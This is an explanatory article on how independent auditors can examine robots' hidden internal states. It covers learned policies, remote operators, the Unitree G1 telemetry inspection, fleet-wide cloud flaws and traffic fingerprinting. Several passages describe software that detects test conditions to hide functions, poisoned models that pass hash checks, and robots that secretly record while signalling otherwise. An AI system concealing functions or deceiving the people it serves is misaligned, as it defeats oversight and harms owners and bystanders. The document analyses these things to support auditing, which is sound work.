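# Auditing the hidden internal states of humanoid and other physical robots

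## What can a robot hide, and from whom?

A humanoid robot is a machine of roughly human shape that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. Anyone in the room can watch it move, but will find it much harder to notice its software, its network traffic, what happens to its camera and microphone data, or a person steering it remotely. Auditing a robot means finding out about these things without relying on the maker's word. An auditor is a person or body, independent of the maker and operator, that checks claims about a robot. Auditors examine the robot's internal state, which is everything inside it that shapes its next action: sensor readings, memory, software settings, the activations of its neural networks, and the commands it receives.

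Humanoids are on their way into private homes. 1X (2026), a US robotics company, announced in April that its factory in Hayward, California, had started full-scale production of NEO, a household humanoid. The company said the factory could build 10,000 robots a year and that it planned to ship the first ones to customers in 2026. Buyers can order one for $20,000, according to the BGR trade-press article *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

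### From the camera to the motor

When a robot's owner asks for a cup, a learned policy, which is a trained neural network, turns the request and the robot's sensor readings into movement commands. Engineers call the policy a vision-language-action model if it takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction as input.

Another American maker, Figure, describes its own version in *Introducing Helix 02*, which covers a system of three neural networks. System 2 interprets the scene and an instruction, such as to go back to the top rack and pick up the cups, and passes on a goal as numbers, not words. System 1 combines that goal with data from the head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip sensors and joint positions, and produces target positions for every joint 200 times a second. System 0, a small network of 10 million parameters, keeps the body balanced and sends commands to the actuators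 1,000 times a second. A ten-second reach for a cup therefore involves about 2,000 sets of joint targets and 10,000 sets of actuator commands. In an earlier version, according to Figure's *Helix*, the language layer ran at only 7 to 9 cycles a second.

The motor electronics receive the actuator command and set a current. An electric motor's turning force is roughly proportional to that current (τ ≈ k·i, where k is a constant of the motor), so the current is about the last internal quantity before the arm moves.

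Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built around large AI models, write the same kind of chain as a series of functions. Without their time subscripts it runs:

- o = P(s): perception turns the surroundings s into observations o.
- p = G(u, o): planning turns the instruction u and the observations into a plan p.
- a = Π(o, p): the policy turns observations and plan into an action a.
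- c = K(a, x): kinematic control turns the action, given the robot's present state x, into motor commands c.
- x′ = E(x, c): execution brings the body into a new state x′.

A person standing in the kitchen sees s and x′, and believes they know u. Everything else is internal. Many combinations of o, p and a can end in the same hand closing on the same cup, which is the basic reason an observer cannot determine what a robot is doing just by watching it.

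The maker's servers can influence a robot through the instructions its policy receives. According to 1X's *Redwood AI* (2025), the policy for the company's NEO robot has 160 million parameters and runs on the robot itself, about five times a second, but spoken requests are first processed elsewhere. A language model outside the robot works out from the conversation what the owner wants, and another outside program converts that goal into a vector (a list of numbers), which the policy receives as its instruction. An owner who asks for a cup cannot see whether the vector means "cup". 1X has since promised that NEO's own computer will handle perception, reasoning and decision-making without heavy use of the cloud, so some of this processing may now happen on the robot.

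Connected robots usually have two more links to the maker. One carries telemetry, the data a robot sends to a remote server about its own state. The other brings updates to the firmware, the software stored on a device that runs its hardware. An update can change any function in the chain overnight, even though the robot may still fetch cups exactly as before.

A person can also control the robot remotely in place of the policy. Roboticists call this teleoperation. The product page for 1X's *NEO* offers a "Scheduled Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee can remotely supervise the robot through a task it has not learned. According to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech news article, the owner schedules the session and admits the expert by voice or phone. The expert looks through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and steers with a virtual-reality headset. Light rings in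 place of the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected. BGR adds that the expert can hear through the robot. Presumably the expert's movements replace the action a, while the balance controller keeps running. The ear lights are a useful signal, but because software controls them, an outsider needs another test to detect an operator when the lights are off.

### Four sources of concealment

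If the robot stopped for two seconds on its way to the kitchen with its head turned towards a desk full of letters, the owner would want to know why.

It may be a mapping routine that the company never documented. Such secrecy by the maker is the ordinary case. Somebody at the company has the information, and the company keeps it private for commercial reasons. Companies also leave information out of their demonstrations. Figure presented its robot emptying a dishwasher as fully autonomous, but The Decoder, in *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, noted that the company gave no error rates and no number of attempts. When the information already exists, an auditor needs a way to get it, and one accurate design document could settle the question of the desk. The auditor can take a unit apart, record its traffic, or ask for documents and, if necessary, compel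 the company to produce them.

A robot's maker may deliberately hide functions in it against the interest of its user or of society, a practice called software doping. The design document is then of little use to an auditor, because the people who wrote it have a reason to mislead. Tests that the maker can anticipate don't help much either, because software can detect test conditions and hide the function. The auditor needs measurements that the maker did not arrange and code that the maker did not select. An auditor who finds a hidden function may still not know whether someone planted it or forgot to remove a diagnostic tool, and the best evidence of that is likely to be the company's internal correspondence.

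Perhaps nobody at the company knows either. A learned policy can pick up a habit of pausing at desks from its training data without any engineer having written or wanted it. Figure says that System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. A patient reviewer could have read that code, but nobody can read 10 million parameters in the same way, so disclosing the whole network would not answer the owner's question. Experiments can help. An auditor can move the letters, change the lighting, look at the activations inside the network, and see what makes the pause disappear.

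The remaining possibility is that an intruder has altered the robot. The maker's documents may then be complete and truthful and still not match the robot in the house. An auditor can look for such changes by comparing the robot with a trusted copy. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if the data change, makes this comparison quick. Remote attestation, a signed report from protected hardware, can show which software the robot has loaded or run. Whether the comparison reveals the change depends on where it was made. Gong and colleagues distinguish attacks that poison the model itself from attacks on the supporting software, such as a tampered package in the robot's software supply chain. If someone poisoned the model before the maker released it, every robot in the fleet carries the same poisoned file, so the hashes match and don't reveal the attack.

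Any of the four explanations can account for the same two-second pause, so an auditor who starts with the wrong one may collect much sound evidence that is irrelevant to the case.

### Five claims and five levels of access

An audit has to test claims specific enough to be false. For the robot and the cup, the five claims concern which software ran, what the robot sensed, what data it transmitted, who gave the command, and why it acted.

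In practice, an auditor checks the software claim first, because any other finding holds only for the version examined. The sensing claim covers what the cameras and microphones captured, which can be more than the task needed. What left the house has to be checked separately, since a robot can film without transmitting and can transmit something other than what it filmed. Smartmania reports that 1X has promised to blur people in the remote expert's view. To check this, an auditor would have to know whether the blurring happens on the robot or on a server that has already received the unblurred video. The command could come from the owner, a schedule, the policy's response to the scene, an employee with a headset or an intruder.

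The claim about why the robot acted is the hardest to check, because it is causal. It concerns what the robot would have done if something had been different, which a recording of a single event cannot show. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar distinction between establishing what happened and explaining it. Its hypothetical example is a care robot in the home of an elderly woman. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor, and paramedics find the robot wandering about. The robot was supposed to call for help after a fall, but it did not. Logs might show that the fall detector never fired, or that it fired and the call failed, but the family would still want to know why. According to the paper, they would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill, and might still get no answer because the company may lack the tools to investigate.

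How many of the five claims an auditor can check depends on access.

| Who is checking | What they can reach | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Movements, sounds, indicator lights, perhaps radio signals | Nearly all of the internal state |
| Owner | Also the app, the settings, the home network and the choice of commands | The contents of encrypted traffic, the firmware, the policy |
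| Laboratory with a purchased unit | Also circuit boards, memory chips, any firmware it can extract, and repeated tests | The maker's servers, and other customers' robots |
| Investigator with the maker's cooperation | Also source code, model weights, server logs and engineers | Whatever the maker chooses not to hand over |
| Authority with legal powers | Also internal correspondence and testimony, under threat of penalty | Records that nobody kept |

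Computer scientists use a coarser distinction between black-box access, which shows only inputs and outputs, and white-box access, which also shows code, model weights and internal values. Gong and colleagues add a grey-box level between the two and a level for no access, and apply the scale to both attackers and defenders. An owner normally has black-box access to the robot's policy. A laboratory starts with the same access and examines as much of the internal system as the hardware allows. Security researchers who did this with the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, found it sending telemetry to remote servers. White-box access usually requires the maker's agreement or a court order.

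The ranking is not strict, though. A laboratory that is free to break its robot can catch a transmission that a cooperative maker left out of its documents, either deliberately or because its engineers had lost track of it. Legal powers give the most access in principle, but they depend on records. If the robot in Winfield's story stored nothing about the minutes before the fall, no subpoena could produce a record of them, and a neighbour who filmed them on a phone would have better evidence than the regulator.

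Bystanders deserve more attention than their place at the bottom suggests. Guests, cleaners and children have not agreed to any terms of service. They also have no app, so they can rely only on what the robot shows outwardly.

### When concealment becomes deception

*Robot Betrayal*, a 2020 paper by the philosopher John Danaher, sets three conditions for robotic deception. The robot uses a signal, such as speech or a human-like cue; the signal violates the expectations people normally attach to it, usually by being false or misleading; and this serves an ulterior end, either the robot's own or a third party's. The paper then divides cases of deception by what the signal is about.

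External state deception concerns the world outside the robot, as when a medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment. In superficial state deception, the robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks, for example by complaining of pain. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it has. The main example, from Kaminski and colleagues, is a robot that turns its eyes away from a person while a concealed camera keeps recording.

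Danaher thinks critics worry too much about robots faking feelings. His position, which he calls ethical behaviourism, is that nobody can directly inspect another person's feelings either, so consistent behaviour is the best evidence there is. A robot that behaves affectionately in every respect therefore deceives nobody merely by being a robot. He takes concealed capacities more seriously. Drawing on Avishai Margalit's account of betrayal, he argues that companion robots can enter "thick" relations with their users, like those between friends and family, and that such relations carry a duty of loyalty. A companion that secretly films for a company breaks that duty, while a robot barista that did the same would do a lesser wrong because customers have only a market relation with it.

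The distinction between a robot's feelings and its hidden hardware is useful even to readers who reject the idea of robot friendship. Behaviour may be the only possible evidence of a feeling, but an auditor can look for a concealed camera regardless of how the robot's eyes behave, because the camera is a physical part with a data connection.

Danaher's definition also excludes a robot that sends telemetry and gives no sign either way. The robot has concealed something, but without a misleading signal it has not deceived anyone. He allows that transparency can be desirable in such cases too. His requirement of an ulterior end is more contentious. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot can create false beliefs without anyone intending it, and that the wrong lies in the harmful effects. Their view requires an auditor to show that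 people formed a false belief and that harm followed. Danaher's view also requires someone to establish whose purpose the signal served, and the maker or the owner usually holds that evidence.

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero and colleagues (2024) used an online survey to test whether ordinary people distinguish between Danaher's three categories. They recruited 507 people and kept 498 after screening, though the three groups in their results add up to 496. Each participant read one short story. In the story about concealment, Alex rents a holiday home in an area with recent robberies and cannot cancel. A robot housekeeper cleans the house and shows no other capability, but it records video while it works, including when Alex is there, without Alex's knowledge. In the other two stories, a robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be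 home soon, and a robot shop worker complains of soreness and low pay.

| Story | Participants | Approval (−100 to +100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret recording | 161 | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 (73%) |
| Complaint of soreness | 166 | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 (55%) |
| Lie about the husband | 169 | +22.7 | 62.4 | 93 (55%) |

The differences in approval are large and fit Danaher's view that concealment is the worst of the three, but they support his reasons less strongly. Each category had only one story, and the stories differ in much besides the type of deception. For example, one lie is meant kindly, while the recording invades a guest's privacy. There was also no version with an ordinary hidden camera, so the survey cannot show how much of the anger had to do with a robot. When asked which behaviour they had in mind, only 97 of the 161 participants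 in the recording group explicitly named the recording. The text also told all participants about the filming, which Alex, in the story, never discovers.

The recording group also differed from the others in whom they blamed. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, 129 of the group's 161 participants (80%, though the paper's discussion gives 85%) thought that someone besides the robot had been deceptive. Of these, 111 named the owner or manager of the house, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. In each of the other two groups, about three quarters named nobody else. The story leaves out who set up the recording, so these were guesses, and a guest with a bystander's access could not have checked them.

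## What does taking a robot apart and watching its network traffic reveal?

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) documents step by step the laboratory inspection that found the Unitree G1 sending telemetry to remote servers. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches belongs to Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells security products for robots. He argues that humanoids need the kind of AI security tool that Alias develops, so he has a commercial reason to find problems. He also published enough raw figures for readers to check several of his conclusions, some of which don't hold up.

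### From the chest plate to the outgoing message

Alias began with the hardware, hanging the robot in a harness, removing its chest plate and photographing the main circuit board. The parts included an eight-core Rockchip processor, flash storage, working memory and a shielded module for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. An auditor can check such a list against the maker's data sheet for undeclared parts. A microphone or mobile-phone modem is hard to hide once the case is open, but photographs don't show when a microphone is on.

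Next, an auditor wants a copy of the file system, which holds the robot's programs, settings and logs. Alias copied all of it from a production G1, but for safety reasons did not publish how it first got in. With a copy, the auditor can search the maker's programs without running them. On the G1, the program that starts and supervises the others still contained 12,847 symbols, which are the names programmers give to functions and variables. Companies often remove these before shipping, but Unitree had left them in, so Alias could reconstruct much of the program's structure. Some of the software in storage is never used, so finding a program there does not show that the robot runs it.

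To learn which software runs, the auditor lists the active services on a working robot. Alias counted 22 that start when the G1 boots, including walking, balance, voice, chat, Bluetooth and updates. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the voice service continuously captured sound from two microphones and passed it to an internal data stream. He treats the service's 1.15 GB of memory use as consistent with recording, but this is weaker evidence, since a loaded speech-recognition model could use as much.

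The auditor then records the robot's network connections and matches each one to the program that opened it. This matching usually can't be done from the owner's router. Two of the G1's programs connected to Unitree's servers within five seconds of start-up and reconnected automatically after an interruption. One reported the robot's state and the other handled software updates. A third program had a separate connection for voice chat.

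The telemetry connections used TLS 1.3, the encryption that also protects websites. A recording made at the router would therefore reveal the size and timing of the messages, which allow some inferences, but not their text. Alias got the text from inside the robot. A program has to pass the readable message to an encryption function, and someone with full control of the operating system can attach a probe to that function and copy its input, leaving the encryption intact.

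This step gives the inspection's most direct evidence of what a robot transmits, but it assumes that all the traffic passes through the probed function. The probe would miss traffic that a program encrypts with its own built-in code. This is a realistic worry because the G1's supervising program contains a custom cipher for its settings files, even though a standard encryption library was available.

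### What the G1 sent

The robot was configured to report every 300 seconds. In a ten-minute capture on 9 September 2025, Alias recorded several messages of 4.5 to 4.6 kB each. They contained the voltage and temperature of the battery cells, the robot's orientation, the positions of more than 20 joints, the running services, and processor, memory and disk use.

An engineer could use all of this for maintenance, but the company can also tell from it when somebody is using the robot. Alias found no privacy notice, no request for consent and no way to opt out. The robot gave no light or sound to show that it was recording or transmitting.

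The abstract of the report goes further. It lists audio and visual data among the things the G1 transmits to external servers. The printed message contains neither, and the byte counts make continuous video very unlikely. The robot sent 187,378 bytes to the main server in the ten minutes, so the average rate was

187,378 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,500 bits per second, or 2.5 kbit/s.

Mayoral-Vilches gives the rate as about 1.03 Mbit/s, roughly 400 times higher. At that rate the robot would have sent 77 MB. The figures for the other server disagree even more, because 27,301 bytes in ten minutes is 0.36 kbit/s and the stated rate is 0.39 Mbit/s.

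The higher numbers probably describe short bursts. Linux, the robot's operating system, keeps a "delivery rate" for each connection, which measures how fast a recent batch of data got through. Mayoral-Vilches uses the same term. A single 4.6 kB message delivered in 36 milliseconds would register as about 1.03 Mbit/s, even if the connection then stayed silent for five minutes. If so, the rate is real but cannot support his conclusion that the data flowed continuously.

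A modest video stream needs around 1 Mbit/s, so the data the main server received could hold only about a second and a half of video. Common speech formats need much less, but still 6 kbit/s or more, so an uninterrupted recording of the room would not fit either. The data could hold a few still pictures or short sound clips.

The total is also too large for the stated schedule. Two 4.6 kB reports come to 9.2 kB, but the robot sent about twenty times as much. If the traffic consisted entirely of such reports, the robot sent about 41 of them, one every 15 seconds. Encryption overhead and signals that keep the connection open would explain part of the excess, and other types of message might explain the rest. Or the counter may have been running since the connection opened, and 41 reports at 300-second intervals would take a little under three and a half hours. The published totals fit all of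 these explanations, which have different implications for privacy.

| Data | What Alias found inside the robot | What Alias found leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, joints, orientation, services | Programs that collect them | The readable text of the messages |
| Sound | Continuous capture from two microphones | None in the printed message; no volume listed for the voice-chat connection |
| Video | A depth camera and software for streaming to Amazon's cloud | None in the printed message; too few bytes for a stream |
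| Maps from the laser scanner | Internal data streams | None in the printed message |

A robot can transmit data if it has the necessary parts, software and connection, but a transmission has been observed only if somebody read the data on their way out or at least measured a flow that could have carried them. Alias showed that the G1 can send video and does send telemetry. In the chapter's conclusion, Mayoral-Vilches claims only a "capability" for audio and video surveillance. His evidence supports that claim, but the abstract overstates it.

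A robot's ability to stream images still matters, because an update or a remote command could start a stream on a robot that has never sent a picture. But an owner deciding what to do about recordings that may already exist needs to know whether the robot made and sent any.

The voice chat is the largest open question. A robot that answers questions through a remote server has to send it either the sound or a transcript. Mayoral-Vilches lists the connection but not how much data it carried, so his figures don't show whether the robot sends speech only after a user addresses it.

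He also describes the telemetry servers as Chinese. The configuration he prints has one server name for China and a separate global default, so an auditor would have to check the server's location for each robot and region.

### The part that Alias could not read

Unitree encrypts the settings files that control which services the G1 starts. The outer cipher uses the same key on every G1, according to Mayoral-Vilches, and Alias recovered it in less than 0.02 seconds. The inner cipher uses identifiers from each robot's hardware. After more than 500 attempts, Alias still had not worked out the formula for the inner cipher's starting value or one of the transformations it applies. The supervising program also blocked attempts to attach a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and looking at its memory.

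Alias could therefore watch which services started but could not read those settings directly. A rule that applies only in rare circumstances might not show up in a few sessions of watching.

Mayoral-Vilches reached opposite judgements about the same features. He gave the G1 a security rating of B+ and thought its protection was probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. Later he called the robot a Trojan horse, partly because owners cannot change the encrypted settings or permanently stop the telemetry services, which restart after being stopped. Both judgements can be right, because encryption that keeps intruders out of the settings also keeps out the owner and any auditor the owner hires.

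Unitree released its own statement, which appears in a 29 September 2025 update to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), a news article about a wider set of security problems in the company's robots. Settling the question of audio and video would require a longer recording of network traffic on every connection, including the voice chat, while a person talks to the robot and uses its camera. Ideally, someone with no security products to sell would make the recording.

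### A lawnmower with its own mobile connection

In March 2026 Alias published *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026), a study of three cheaper kinds of machine: a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton for walkers and a window-cleaning robot. The researchers gave Alias's own AI tool the machines' names and let it look for weaknesses while a human operator supervised. They report that it helped find 38 flaws in about 7 hours of work, compared with an estimated 33 hours for experts.

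The researchers say these times were not controlled measurements. An outside team examined the exoskeleton without the tool and reached similar results in about 5 hours. That supports the findings, but it suggests the tool's speed advantage is smaller than the headline figure.

The lawnmower, a Hookii Neomow, sent short status signals every 5 seconds and its GPS position every 30 seconds, all unencrypted, so anyone on the network path could read its location. In one session of unstated length, the researchers counted 8,472 packets totaling 566,669 bytes. The average packet was 67 bytes, which fits brief signals better than detailed data.

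Far more data, over 8.4 GB, stayed in the mower's storage, including camera pictures and 456 MB of 3D maps of the property. The telemetry connection carried only about 1/800 as much data as the maps contained, so the maps cannot have left that way during the session. But the mower could also send files over a separate connection, and its log recorded more than 20 upload attempts there within 39 seconds, which an auditor watching only the telemetry would have missed.

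The mower also contained a 4G modem with its own mobile connection, and the researchers found no documented setting that turns it off. Data sent through the modem bypass the owner's Wi-Fi. Mayoral-Vilches had recommended blocking the G1's telemetry servers with a firewall, but a firewall only blocks traffic that passes through it. An owner who records all traffic at the router would likewise miss anything sent through the modem. An auditor can find the modem by opening the case, listing the devices attached to the processor, or measuring radio emissions near the machine.

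Some of the study's other findings have weaker evidence. The claim that the window cleaner reports its position in batches every 0.7 seconds comes from the maker's own description of the data format. The researchers saw an apparent leak of another company's data once and could not reproduce it. To test whether the window cleaner's customers could exercise their privacy rights, they also tried 18 plausible kinds of address on the cloud service, and every request returned "not found". That shows the service has no automatic function at those addresses, but a company can also handle privacy requests by email.

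Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three makers. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, replied that it was not accepting reports from outside security researchers. IOActive (2026), a US security company, compared the results with its own 2017 robot tests and concluded that makers were still leaving out the same basic protections, such as authentication and signed firmware. One of IOActive's employees co-wrote the study, so its conclusion is not independent.

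### From one robot to a fleet

An inspection of one G1 proves that Unitree sold at least one robot that sends such telemetry. The auditor can only infer whether the others do, and the strength of that inference depends on what the robots share. If the program files on a second G1 produce the same hashes, anything the auditor learned from the code applies to both. But their settings and the instructions they receive from the server may still differ. A maker can also send an update to only one customer.

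A clean result carries over much less well. Suppose a maker has put a hidden function in a share p of its robots, and an auditor inspects n of them, chosen at random, with a method that would certainly find it. The chance that all n are clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If half the fleet has the function (p = 0.5), an auditor who examines one robot will miss it half the time. If 30 robots turn out clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 10% of the fleet has it. Few laboratories will buy 30 humanoids. Researchers who studied one Unitree robot dog had to pool their own money to buy it.

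Auditors also need to sample traffic over time. If a robot makes one brief upload a day at a random moment, a ten-minute recording has about a 0.7% chance of catching it (10 minutes out of 1,440).

Findings also go out of date as firmware changes. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) described two ways to take control of that robot dog, the Unitree Go2, one tied to firmware version 1.1.7 and the other to 1.1.11. Laflamme later found two flaws in the G1. When *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) covered them in August, nobody had verified which firmware versions fixed them. A later account, *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), lists versions 1.5.2 and below as affected. Version 1.5.5.0, which Unitree released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked the fix himself.

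Unitree had already changed its cloud service in July. The service used to give a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer, and the company added a check that the customer owned the robot. An auditor who ran the same test on the same G1 in June and in August could therefore have got different results even if the robot hadn't changed. The audit record has to include the date as well as the firmware version, because part of the system runs on the maker's servers.

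The strongest evidence about whole fleets has come from those servers. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that in February 2026, engineer Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller when he found he could access about 6,700 others, along with their floor plans and live video. The fault was in DJI's access controls. DJI said it had been working on a fix before the flaw became public.

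Alias found a password in the lawnmower and used it to connect to the maker's message server. The server still had its factory-set administrator login, which let the researchers count 267 connected mowers, a number they could not have learned from the one mower, and confirm that the same password worked across the fleet.

Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher known as tokay0 bought two Shark robot vacuums, extracted a digital certificate from one and used it to control the other. Over 24 hours he observed more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region of the company's cloud service, and saw replies linked to the command function for about 674,000 of them. He demonstrated control of only the second vacuum, so the larger numbers indicate how many might have been exposed. Nobody has published evidence that criminals used the flaw. SharkNinja fixed it on its servers in July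 2026, and owners did not need to install anything.

### What the law allows

Owning a robot gives an auditor fairly broad rights over the machine and hardly any over the maker's servers. The details differ by country.

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, including firmware. The Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions, one of which covers good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. An auditor who wants to read a robot's encrypted settings would have to fit the work within this exemption, which needs renewal every three years and does not override other laws.

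The European Union's Software Directive lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program while running it, and a contract cannot remove that right. Decompiling the program, which means turning machine code back into something a programmer can read, is allowed under narrower conditions, mainly to make other software work with it. Under the Trade Secrets Directive, taking apart a product that one lawfully possesses is a legitimate way to discover a secret unless the buyer has validly agreed not to, so the purchase contract is worth reading before a laboratory takes a robot apart.

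Unauthorised access to somebody else's computer is an offence under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act, among others. An owner who finds a password stored in their lawnmower does not obviously have permission to use it on the maker's server. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the US Act for good-faith security research. That policy does not protect researchers from civil suits or from prosecution in other countries.

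An audit can also affect other customers. While studying the exoskeleton, the researchers found working email credentials and ran a script that fetched the 20 most recent messages from Hypershell's support mailbox. The people who wrote those messages had not agreed to the company's poor security or to the audit. A successful login would probably have been enough to prove that the mailbox was exposed.

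The safest design for an auditor is the one tokay0 used for the control test, with two purchased robots and no one else's data. It shows that one robot can command another, but the maker or a regulator would still need to establish the size of the problem.

### Public records of known flaws

Before buying anything, an auditor can look up the flaws others have already found. The main international list is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each publicly reported flaw a number. These records can also reveal some of what a robot does in normal operation. For example, an attacker on the network of one mobile robot from the maker MiR could extract all the data it stored, such as images of indoor maps (GCVE, 2020). An auditor can learn from this entry, without access to the robot, that it keeps maps of the buildings it works in.

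*Robot Motion Servers*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers programs that run on the controllers of industrial robots and accept target positions from outside. Researchers from the security company Trend Micro and two universities found that an attacker on a neighbouring network could run their own code through such programs, and that the weakness affected more than one vendor.

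The records have large gaps. Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues (2019) presented a separate catalogue for robots in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)*. A forum post defending it, also titled *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, points out that a CVE entry holds little more than a number, a short description and some links, with no risk assessment or information about a fix. It adds that many robot flaws never get an entry. An empty search result may therefore mean that a robot is sound, that nobody has examined it, or that somebody has examined it but did not register the results.

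Alias is authorised to assign CVE numbers, and it assigned the one for the MiR robot. In 2026 it chose not to request any for the 38 flaws in the lawnmower, the exoskeleton and the window cleaner, because Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues no longer believe that the CVE system does much to get products repaired. A buyer who looks up the lawnmower in the CVE list will find its flaws there only if someone else has registered them.

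## What can be inferred without opening the robot?

An auditor who cannot open a robot or decrypt its messages can still measure its side channels from the outside. These are by-products of operation, such as packet timing, radio emission or power use, that reveal hidden activity. Most research on side channels treats them as a way to spy on people, so auditors have to adapt methods conceived as attacks.

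### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption scrambles the contents of packets sent over a network, but anyone on their path can still record each packet's size, direction and time. A robot exchanges different messages when it closes its gripper than when it moves its arm, so these records differ too.

What an observer can learn from network traffic depends on where they intercept it. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2025), a paper on disguising smart-home traffic, someone who intercepts a home's Wi-Fi signal can examine each device separately. Someone between the router and the internet provider sees only the household's combined traffic, because the router replaces each device's address with its own. An owner can separate the devices' traffic by recording it at the router. A neighbour may also learn a lot, since *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2026) found that cheap hardware and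 simple analysis were enough to infer residents' activities, movements and daily routines from wireless traffic.

To link traffic to actions, a researcher records the traffic while the robot performs known actions and labels each recording with the action. The researcher then uses the labeled recordings to train a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings by action.

### Four actions of a robot arm

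*On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* (Tang, Barradas and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the University of Waterloo in Canada in which a computer sent encrypted commands to a Kinova Gen3 arm. The team wrote scripts for four actions: picking up and placing an object, pouring water, turning on a switch and pressing a key. They recorded each action 50 times, varying the speed, route and object positions. Each recording lasted 5 to 30 seconds.

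Tang and colleagues first tried four classifiers that others had developed to recognise which website someone is visiting. Guessing among four equally common actions would be right 25% of the time. Two of the classifiers were right 69.5% and 71.5% of the time, but the two that used deep learning were right only 26.5% and 29% of the time. The researchers blame the small amount of data and the classifiers' failure to capture the exact timing of commands.

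Their own method looks for individual commands first. A command to move the arm in a straight line takes a short time and usually brings a longer reply from the arm, while commands to open or close the gripper produce packets of just over 100 bytes in both directions. The program slides a template x of such a pattern along the recorded traffic y and calculates a score at each position m:

r[m] = Σ x[n] · y[n + m]

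For example, with an invented template (0, 1, 3) and traffic (1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 0), the scores at the four possible positions are 0, 3, 10 and 3. The highest score, 10, shows where the command occurred. The program then counts the matches, measures their lengths and the gaps between them, and passes these figures to a classifier along with general statistics such as the number of packets.

This method reached 97% accuracy in ten-fold cross-validation. The researchers divided the 200 recordings into ten groups, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. The classifier mislabeled about six recordings. It sometimes confused the switch with the key, and pouring with picking and placing, which both involve gripping an object.

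The 97% accuracy holds only if the robot performs no actions other than the four known ones, which the researchers call a closed-world assumption. If the arm opened a drawer, the classifier would still label that as one of the four. This is a serious limitation for humanoids, since robots built around large AI models follow open-ended instructions, according to Gong and colleagues. The researchers also seem to have chosen the match threshold by comparing accuracy on the same 200 recordings, which may have raised the result a little.

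### A smaller arm and a lower score

Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja (2022), in *Can You Still See Me?*, reported only about 60% accuracy, but on a harder task. They used a small uARM Swift Pro arm and a laptop to imitate teleoperation over an encrypted connection. Their classifier had to distinguish seven kinds of movement along one, two or three axes, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time. It had to recognise each movement on its own, with no sequence of commands to match, and in the basic test each movement was only a millimetre long.

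When the researchers combined movements into four warehouse jobs, the classifier recognised 97% of pushes and pulls, 88% of packing jobs and 84% of pick-and-place jobs. The two papers' results are therefore closer than their headline figures suggest.

The score for single movements rose to nearly 100% when Shah and colleagues added delay or packet loss to their emulated network. They call these conditions realistic, but they tested losses of 10% to 50% and cite 5% to 10% as enough to seriously harm a connection. They suggest that delay makes the timing of different movements more distinct. This is doubtful, because a delay unrelated to the movement adds no information about it. If they recorded each kind of movement in a separate run, the classifier may have learned to recognise the run. Packet time was its most influential feature, which fits that explanation. An auditor can avoid the problem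 by mixing the actions in random order and testing the classifier on data from days it was not trained on.

### From spying to auditing

Both papers treat traffic analysis as a privacy attack. An auditor with the owner's consent has a large advantage over a spy because the auditor can control what happens in the room. Cameras usually send more data when the scene changes, since video compression mainly stores the differences between frames. *Analyzing Consumer IoT Traffic from Security and Privacy Perspectives* (2024), a survey, describes methods that use this to find hidden cameras by looking for traffic that matches human motion.

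An auditor could divide an hour into 20 three-minute periods and have someone walk around in front of the robot during ten of them, chosen at random. If the walking had no effect on network traffic, the chance that those ten periods would also be the ten with the most traffic would be 1 in 184,756. An exact match would therefore be strong evidence that the scene affects what the robot sends. It would not prove that the robot sends video, because the robot might report its position whenever it turns its head to follow somebody. The test would also miss a robot that stores its pictures and uploads them at night.

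Tang and Shah recorded the link between a controller and an arm, but a humanoid may have no such link outside its body. The policy of 1X's NEO runs inside the robot, so the commands to its hand don't have to cross the home network. An auditor monitoring traffic at the router could still see when the robot uploads something after a conversation, and perhaps when a remote operator connects.

Tang and colleagues assume that both ends of the connection are trustworthy. The biggest difference in an audit is that the maker, who controls both ends, may have something to hide and can disguise the traffic. The simplest disguise is padding, which adds meaningless bytes to make packets the same size. The researchers tested this by rounding packets up to multiples of 800 bytes, which increased traffic by about 700%. The classifier was still right about 70% of the time, because padding leaves the timing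 unchanged.

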